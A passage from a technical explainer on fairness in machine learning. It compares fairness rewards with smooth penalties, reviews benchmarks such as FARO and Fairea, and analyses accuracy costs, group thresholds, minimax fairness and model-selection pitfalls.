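Because g̃ᵢ must never be smaller than gᵢ, it can't be a gap in average probabilities. If the probabilities are 0.51 in A and 0.49 in B, the smooth gap is 0.02 but the counted gap is 1, so a learner could reduce the smooth gap to almost nothing without changing a decision. One valid choice is to use max(0, 1 + f) for each person in A and min(1, f) for each person in B. Here f is about 0.04 in A and −0.04 in B, so the gap is 1.08 and the learner still has a large violation to reduce.

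This division of labour also weakens the case for fairness rewards when the measure is a black box, because an auditor's program can supply the value that adjusts the weights while a smooth approximation trains the model. The designer needs a policy gradient only if no smooth approximation has a gradient that points in roughly the right direction.

### Limits on the loss, tested on census data

To avoid counts, some researchers compare prediction losses between groups rather than decisions. Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) tested this on US census data in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*. In one task, they trained a small network to predict which of 17,917 people in Oklahoma earned more than $50,000, while limiting the difference in average loss between white and non-white people.

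The table shows averages over ten runs on test data. ALM and SSL-ALM adjust multipliers, as reductions do, and add a squared penalty. Stochastic Ghost solves a small optimisation problem at each step. Switching Subgradient tries to reduce the loss when the limit is met, and the violation of the limit when it is not. Fairret is a library of smooth penalties, used here to penalise differences in accuracy. The gap is the demographic parity gap, which for two groups is twice the measure in the paper.

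| Method | Gap | Error |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness term | 0.196 | 20.9% |
| Fairret penalty | 0.182 | 21.1% |
| Switching Subgradient | 0.206 | 21.2% |
| SSL-ALM | 0.166 | 22.3% |
| Stochastic Ghost | 0.172 | 23.9% |
| ALM | 0.116 | 24.4% |

All the methods left a substantial gap. This isn't surprising, since a classifier can predict two groups equally well and still approve them at very different rates. Switching Subgradient illustrates the problem. In the training curves, it met the limit on losses better than any other method, yet its gap in decisions was slightly wider than with no fairness term. (Kliachkin and colleagues offer a different explanation elsewhere in the paper, that the method favoured low loss over the limit.)

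A second task compared people in Virginia across five categories of marital status. A penalty and the firm limits did about equally well, but the penalty was more sensitive to its weight. Kliachkin and colleagues also note that no existing algorithm has a convergence guarantee for problems this general.

### A smooth penalty inside a reward model

Language models often learn from a reward model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. A reward model is differentiable, so a designer can train it with a smooth fairness penalty and then use it to score text, even though there are too many possible texts to sum over. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) does this with a method called FARO.

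For each pair of answers, the reward model gives a probability that the preferred answer is better:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(reward of preferred answer − reward of other answer)))

The demographic parity version of FARO limits how much the average of p can differ between groups. Since p is the probability of agreeing with the human choice, this constraint is closer to requiring equal accuracy than equal approval rates. To save computation, FARO compares every other group with one reference group, so ten groups need 9 comparisons instead of 45. But if each group may differ from the reference by 0.05, two of them may differ from each other by 0.10.

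The paper calls its training a proxy-Lagrangian, but the printed algorithm uses average probabilities for both the model and the multipliers. It therefore lacks the count that would correct a misleading penalty. The paper also says that the smooth gap is an upper bound on the true gap, but the rounding example contradicts this. If p were 0.51 for every pair in one group and 0.49 for every pair in another, the model would rank all of the first group's pairs correctly and all of the second group's wrongly, but the smooth gap would be only 0.02.

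The algorithm also restarts the model from random parameters in each round and returns the average of all the final parameters. Averaging is safe only for simpler, convex problems. With separately trained neural networks, it can produce a poor network, so Cotter and colleagues keep the models separate.

On census employment data, FARO reduced the demographic parity gap from 0.037 to 0.007, while accuracy rose slightly, from 87.7% to 88.9%. The paper defines this gap using average probabilities, which FARO also trains on. The table shows bias scores on BBQ's ambiguous questions; lower scores are better.

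| Language model | Original | FARO, demographic parity | FARO, equalised odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 14.73 | 6.81 | 12.96 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 11.91 | 9.15 | 10.86 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.44 | 9.11 | 10.87 |

For the demographic parity version, accuracy on these questions fell by less than one point for Gemma and rose for the other two models. These changes are relative to the original language model, so they include both the effect of the fairness limits and the effect of training a reward model. A reward model trained on the same preferences without the limits would have been a better control. The reward model also chose the answers itself in this test, so the scores don't show whether a language model trained on its rewards would become less biased.

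### Rewards and penalties compared directly

Few experiments compare a fairness reward with a smooth penalty while keeping the rest of the method the same. The best evidence for rewards in ordinary classification comes from Petrović and colleagues, whose policy-gradient method achieved better trade-offs than seven other models. But comparing different models doesn't show that sampling caused the improvement. When there are only two possible decisions, an exact gradient of the same objective should do at least as well.

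Hu and Rangwala's two papers come closer to a controlled comparison, and the penalty performed better in them. However, the bandit's fairness term cancelled out on average, so the comparison was not a good test of fairness rewards. Eshuijs and colleagues' supervised classifier also outperformed their RL methods on the full dataset, but those methods were rewarded for accuracy, with larger rewards for some groups.

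Research on smooth penalties rarely compares them with a policy gradient. Yao and colleagues compared their sigmoid with reductions and with a reweighting method. On COMPAS and Bank Marketing, they found the sigmoid fairer than either alternative. On Adult, they claim an advantage only over reweighting. Khatti and colleagues compared smooth functions with one another, and Kliachkin and colleagues compared ways of enforcing a limit.

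A proper test would train the same network on the same data using each of five methods: a shared reward, per-decision credit, the exact gradient, a steep sigmoid and the proxy-Lagrangian. Each method would get the same computing time and the same number of tuning attempts. The test would measure the gap both with random decisions and with a fixed threshold, because a method that does well on the first measurement may do badly on the second.

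For simple measures, the theory already predicts that the exact gradient will match or beat sampled gradients. The result is harder to predict for a black-box measure of a whole batch. Nobody seems to have run the experiment for that case, which would compare a shared reward that has a good baseline with a smooth approximation whose weight depends on the program's output.

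## How much accuracy does a fairness reward cost, and how is the cost measured?

The loss in accuracy depends mainly on which fairness measure the designer rewards and how certain the classifier's predictions are. Requiring equal approval rates can lower a perfect classifier's accuracy by ten percentage points, but the loss can be about one point when many applicants are borderline. Requiring equal opportunity doesn't lower a perfect classifier's accuracy at all. The published loss also depends on which of many trained models the researcher reports.

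### The trade-off curve

Suppose a designer uses the reward accuracy − λ × gap and trains one classifier for each of several values of λ. Plotting the classifiers' accuracies against their gaps gives a trade-off curve. A single point from each method's curve may not show which method is better. If method X reaches 80% accuracy with a gap of 0.02 and method Y reaches 83% with a gap of 0.08, neither is clearly better, because X might reach 84% with a gap of 0.08.

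*The cost of fairness in classification* (Menon and Williamson, 2017) defines an ideal version of this curve, the "fairness frontier". It gives the smallest extra error that any classifier can have at each required level of fairness. The frontier starts flat because the most accurate classifier already has some degree of fairness, and it never falls as the requirement gets stricter.

A fairness term can occasionally raise a classifier's accuracy, because training does not produce the best possible classifier. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) found that some fairness methods had higher test accuracy than ordinary boosted trees. They suggest that the methods' extra computing time may be one reason.

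### Equal approval rates and a perfect classifier

Suppose, as before, that 60 of the 100 applicants in group A and 40 of the 100 in group B would repay. The groups' base rates, meaning the shares who would repay, are then 0.6 and 0.4, so a perfect classifier has a demographic parity gap of 0.2. The table shows the best a bank can do with equal approval rates.

| Rule | Mistakes in A | Mistakes in B | Accuracy |
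|---|---|---|---|
| Approve exactly the repayers | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Approve 60 in each group | 0 | 20 | 90% |
| Approve 50 in each group | 10 | 10 | 90% |
| Approve 40 in each group | 20 | 0 | 90% |

No learning method can avoid this loss. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves that when two groups have equal approval rates, their error rates add up to at least the difference in their base rates, which is 0.2 here. This is because a group's error rate can't be smaller than the difference between its approval rate and its base rate.

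Overall accuracy can hide the loss if one group is small. If A made up 90% of applicants and the bank approved 60% of each group, accuracy would be 98% overall but only 80% in B.

Equal opportunity doesn't require any loss of accuracy here, since a perfect classifier always satisfies it. The same is true of accuracy parity, which requires equal error rates and which *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) discusses as an alternative to demographic parity.

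### Why uncertain predictions make fairness cheaper

A real classifier's predictions are uncertain for many applicants, and changing one of these close decisions lowers expected accuracy only slightly. For example, if an applicant would repay with probability 0.52, refusing the loan instead of approving it lowers the chance of a correct decision from 0.52 to 0.48. If the classifier were perfect, every decision the bank changed would become a mistake.

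Suppose repayment probabilities are spread evenly from 0.2 to 1 in group A and from 0 to 0.8 in group B, so the base rates are again 0.6 and 0.4. The most accurate rule approves everyone above 0.5, which is 62.5% of group A and 37.5% of group B. If the groups are equally large and the reward is accuracy − λ × gap, the best thresholds are 0.5 + λ in A and 0.5 − λ in B until the gap closes at λ = 0.1. The thresholds are then 0.6 and 0.4, and the bank approves half of each group.

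| Largest gap allowed | Accuracy, perfect classifier | Accuracy, uncertain classifier |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 71.3% |
| 0.10 | 95% | 70.8% |
| 0 | 90% | 70.0% |

Closing the gap lowers accuracy by 10 points in one column and 1.25 in the other, although the base rates are the same. However, the uncertain classifier must give up some accuracy to achieve equal opportunity, since a threshold of 0.5 approves 78% of A's repayers and 61% of B's.

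Menon and Williamson show that, in general, the accuracy lost to fairness depends on how closely the probability of repaying tracks the probability of belonging to a particular group. Requiring equal approval rates greatly reduces accuracy when the features that predict repayment also predict group membership, but if those features are unrelated to group membership, the most accurate classifier is already nearly fair.

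All of these figures are calculated as if the labels were correct. *ABCFair* (2024), a benchmark of ten fairness methods, points out that when the labels are biased, removing bias from the predictions lowers measured accuracy. For example, if past records wrongly mark 10% of group B as unqualified, a classifier that correctly approves those people loses ten points of measured accuracy in group B.

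### Which points a weighted reward can reach

A weighted reward can miss useful classifiers. Suppose training can produce only P, Q and R:

| Classifier | Accuracy | Gap | Reward, λ = 0.2 | Reward, λ = 0.3 | Reward, λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Q | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| R | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Q is a reasonable compromise, but it does not earn the highest reward at any λ. On a plot, it lies below the straight line from P to R.

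The bank can solve this by mixing policies. If it uses P for a random half of applicants and R for the rest, its expected accuracy is 0.83, the average of the two. Its gap is at most 0.10, because averaging cannot increase the distance between approval rates. The mixture is therefore better than Q. A single randomised policy can do the same by averaging P's and R's approval probabilities, if the network is flexible enough to represent the result.

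Once the designer allows all such mixtures, the curve has no dents, and every point on it maximizes the reward for some λ. Menon and Williamson prove that the curve has this shape when the measure is a difference in approval rates. Their proof doesn't cover the ratio of approval rates.

A linear penalty still can't single out a point in the middle of a straight stretch of the curve. For the perfect classifier, accuracy falls by 0.5 for each unit of gap removed. If λ is below 0.5, the learner leaves the whole gap of 0.2, and if λ is above 0.5, it closes the gap completely. At exactly 0.5, every point in between earns the same reward. To get a gap of 0.1, the designer can mix the classifiers at the two ends, set a limit on the gap, or square the gap in the penalty. For example, the reward accuracy − 2.5 × gap² is highest at a gap of 0.1.

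*Fair Classification via Unconstrained Optimization* (Alabdulmohsin, 2020) proves that, in a broad setting, the best fair rule sets a threshold for each group and randomizes decisions only for people exactly at the threshold. A bank therefore rarely needs to decide every application by lottery.

### Small losses in public programmes

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, measured the cost in four settings where an organisation can help only a limited number of people or projects:

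- a Kansas county offering mental health support to 500 people at risk of returning to jail
- housing inspectors in San Jose, California, looking for serious safety violations
- El Salvador's education ministry supporting 10,000 students at risk of dropping out
- a hypothetical scheme to help 1,000 school projects that might miss their fundraising targets on the website DonorsChoose.

They chose a separate score threshold for each group so that the true positive rates matched, while keeping the total number of people selected fixed. They set the thresholds on one period's data and tested them on a later period. Without the adjustment, the jail programme's models typically found a 40–100% larger share of the white people who needed help than of the Black people who did. The adjustment made the two rates nearly equal.

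In all four settings, precision (the share of selected cases that needed help) changed by no more than one percentage point, or at most five people on a list of 500. The differences weren't statistically significant, though that doesn't prove they were zero.

These results are consistent with the theory, because Rodolfa and colleagues equalised true positive rates, not approval rates, and their classifiers were far from perfect. The researchers also suggest that scarce resources helped keep the accuracy loss small. When a programme can reach only the highest-risk people, those just above and just below the threshold are almost equally likely to need help, so swapping some of them reduces accuracy only slightly. They expect larger losses where resources are less scarce or where the data predict outcomes much less accurately for one group.

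### Adjusting the trade-off after training

Group thresholds are also a strong baseline for fairness rewards. Cruz and Hardt trained 1,000 models on each of five US census tasks, using 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method with 50 settings each. They took the model with the most accurate underlying scores and adjusted its group thresholds to meet various limits on equalised odds. On test data, the adjusted model matched or beat every other model at every level of fairness. The fairness methods compared included reductions but no policy-gradient methods.

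They blame earlier contrary reports on two mistakes in the comparisons. Researchers often required exact equality from the threshold method but allowed other methods a small gap. Researchers also compared methods built on different models, so an apparent gain in fairness could come from replacing logistic regression with boosted trees.

Cruz and Hardt correct the second mistake by "unprocessing". They take a model trained for fairness and choose a new threshold for each group based on accuracy alone. The resulting accuracy shows how good the model's underlying scores are. If the scores are no better than an ordinary model's, adjusting the ordinary model's thresholds should work at least as well as the fairness training did.

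Thresholds also let a bank change the trade-off without retraining, which a policy trained with a fixed λ usually requires. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, try to combine this flexibility with fairness training. Their method, GFB, learns a representation of the data that moves scores towards the thresholds of the fairest classifier, so that allowing a small gap then recovers more accuracy. After training, a quick search finds the thresholds for whatever gap the user permits.

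They compared whole curves by hypervolume, which is the area of the accuracy–fairness plot that a method's results cover. A larger hypervolume is better. The table compares GFB with FairBayes, which adjusts the thresholds of an ordinary model, and with the better of two methods that need retraining for each trade-off.

| Dataset | FairBayes | GFB | Better retrained method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (photographs) | 0.726 | 0.820 | 0.773 |
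| UTKFace (photographs) | 0.820 | 0.858 | 0.888 |
| Adult | 0.785 | 0.801 | 0.755 |
| COMPAS | 0.760 | 0.816 | 0.841 |

The difference between GFB and FairBayes on Adult is smaller than the variation between runs, which fits Cruz and Hardt's finding that simple thresholds are hard to beat on tabular data. The clearest gain is on CelebA, an image dataset, and Cruz and Hardt didn't test images. GFB handles only two groups and two labels, and the experiments measured only demographic parity.

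Separate thresholds require the bank to use each applicant's group when it decides. *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) notes that this can be illegal in credit and insurance. Training with a fairness reward requires group membership, but the resulting policy doesn't have to take it as an input. Anyone comparing the methods should therefore report which ones use group membership when deciding.

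### How to close a gap without helping anyone

A gap reward depends only on the difference between groups, so a learner can earn it in ways that help nobody. The table shows several classifiers' true positive rates.

| Classifier | Group A | Group B | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for accuracy | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Refuses everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fails both groups equally | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
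| Worsens the better-off group | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Helps the worse-off group | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

The last four earn the same fairness reward, but only the last makes anyone better off. An accuracy term favours it, but if λ is large and helping group B is hard, the learner may learn one of the others instead. The cooperative bandits with the smallest gaps made nearly constant predictions, and on BiasBios, two RL methods had no gap for two rare professions because they classified none of the men or women in them correctly. Menon and Williamson show that even approving each person at random with probability 0.5 gets the best possible score on a broad class of fairness measures.

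When groups are small, a learner can also easily satisfy the fairness measure on its training data but not on new data. Diana and colleagues bound how far a group's error rate on new data can differ from its training error. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the group's size, so the smallest group limits any guarantee that covers all groups.

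Rodolfa and colleagues saw this kind of overfitting when they chose the best model for each ethnic group separately. Hispanic people made up about 11% of the population, and separate models equalised their true positive rate less well than a single model for everyone. When the researchers resampled the data to raise the Hispanic share above 20%, separate models became competitive.

### Rewarding the worst-off group

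Under **minimax fairness**, the learner minimises the highest group error rate rather than the difference between groups. This removes the incentive to worsen the better-off group.

| Classifier | Error in A | Error in B | Gap in error rates | Worst group's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for accuracy | 10% | 25% | 15 points | 25% |
| Equal errors | 25% | 25% | 0 | 25% |
| Minimax | 14% | 20% | 6 points | 20% |

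A reward based on the gap between the groups' errors is highest when the errors are equal, even if equalising them raises A's error without lowering B's. A minimax reward, which depends only on the worse group's error, is higher with a gap of 6 points because both groups then have lower errors than they would if their errors were equal.

Diana and colleagues' algorithm gives each group a weight. In each round, it trains a classifier to minimise the weighted sum of the groups' error rates, then multiplies each group's weight by e^(η × error rate), where η is a step size. Groups with high error rates therefore count for more in the next round. As with reductions, the final policy is a random mixture of the trained classifiers. Getting within 0.01 of the lowest achievable worst-group error takes up to about 3,500 rounds for two groups, assuming each round finds the best classifier. A policy-gradient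 learner could use the same weights to scale its reward for correct decisions.

Strict minimax can greatly reduce overall accuracy while only slightly improving accuracy for the worst group. A second version of the algorithm therefore minimises overall error while keeping every group's error below a chosen limit.

Minimax can also leave groups treated unequally. Groups A and B could both have an error rate of 20%, with all of A's errors being loans to people who default and all of B's being refusals of people who would have repaid. Applying minimax only to false positive rates doesn't solve this, because refusing everyone reduces every group's rate to zero.

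### Comparing with a constant predictor and with Fairea

The simplest check is to compare accuracy with that of a classifier that predicts the more common label for everyone. According to Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, such a classifier would score 54.5% on COMPAS, 75.2% on Adult and 87.3% on Bank Marketing. An accuracy of 88% on Bank Marketing is therefore poor evidence of skill. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem because any classifier that predicts the same label for everyone scores 50%.

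*Fairea* (Hort, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) extends this check to a series of deliberately degraded classifiers. It takes the original model's predictions, replaces a random 10% with the more common label, and measures accuracy and fairness. It repeats this with 20%, 30% and so on up to 100%, when every prediction is the same. A useful fairness method should achieve a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than these classifiers do.

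For example, the logistic regression that Hu and Rangwala trained on Adult had an accuracy of 0.839 and a gap of 0.187. Replacing half its predictions gives an expected accuracy of about 0.795 and a gap of 0.094. Fairea would then place other methods in five regions:

- **Win-win:** more accurate and fairer than the original model.
- **Good trade-off:** fairer but less accurate, and better than the line of altered predictions.
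- **Poor trade-off:** fairer but less accurate, and worse than that line.
- **Inverted trade-off:** more accurate but less fair.
- **Lose-lose:** less accurate and less fair.

Hort and colleagues tested 12 methods for reducing bias. The trade-off between fairness and accuracy was poor in 15% of cases, and both got worse in a further 34%. Chen and colleagues tested 17 methods on eight tasks, using 11 measures of performance. Performance fell significantly in 53% of cases, and fairness improved significantly in 46%. The best method beat the others in only 30% of cases.

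Zhang and colleagues counted only win-wins in their main comparison for CFU. This measure gives no credit to a method that closes a large fairness gap but loses a tiny amount of accuracy.

Fairea's line is easy to beat in some datasets. In the example with uncertain predictions, a constant predictor is right 50% of the time, so halving the gap by Fairea's method lowers accuracy from 71.3% to 60.6%. A method that halved the gap with 62% accuracy would count as a good trade-off, even though group thresholds would halve it with 70.9%. The line is harder to beat when one label is very common, because constant predictions are then accurate.

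### How model selection decides the result

A gap measured on test data has a margin of error. Suppose a classifier approves 80% of repayers in group A and 75% in group B. If the test set has 50 repayers per group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.11 to 0.21, so it is uncertain even which group has the higher approval rate among repayers. For more complicated measures, researchers can use the bootstrap, which recalculates the measure on many random resamples of the test set. Cruz and Hardt compute their intervals this way.

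Choosing the best of many models makes the problem worse. Suppose a researcher trains 40 models that all have a true gap of 0.05, and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The smallest measured gap will be about 0.007 on average. Reporting that gap would suggest that training had almost eliminated unfairness, even though all 40 models are equally unfair. The final measurement therefore needs data that was not used to choose the model, as in RobinHood's safety test.

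Even without noise, the rule for selecting a model affects the measured loss of accuracy. Choosing the model with the smallest fairness gap favours constant predictions, while choosing the most accurate model favours those that ignore the fairness reward. Two researchers using different rules could train the same 40 models and report opposite conclusions about how much accuracy is lost by rewarding fairness.

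A fair comparison of a fairness reward with other methods would report:

- accuracy at several fixed gaps, with the reward formula and the values of λ
- each group's approval, true positive and false positive rates, since a gap alone doesn't show who gained or lost
- results for a constant predictor, for the same learner with λ = 0, and for group thresholds on the most accurate model available
- the selection rule and the number of models tried, with the same tuning budget for every method
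- confidence intervals from the test data, and the variation between training runs
- fairness measures and groups that the reward did not include.

Researchers often neglect the last of these. Criscuolo, Salnitri and Martinenghi observe in *FAIR-CARE* (2026) that most evaluation frameworks cover only a few fairness measures. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation* (2025) reports that reducing one targeted bias in a language model can worsen others, so a model trained to treat men and women alike also needs testing for racial and religious bias.
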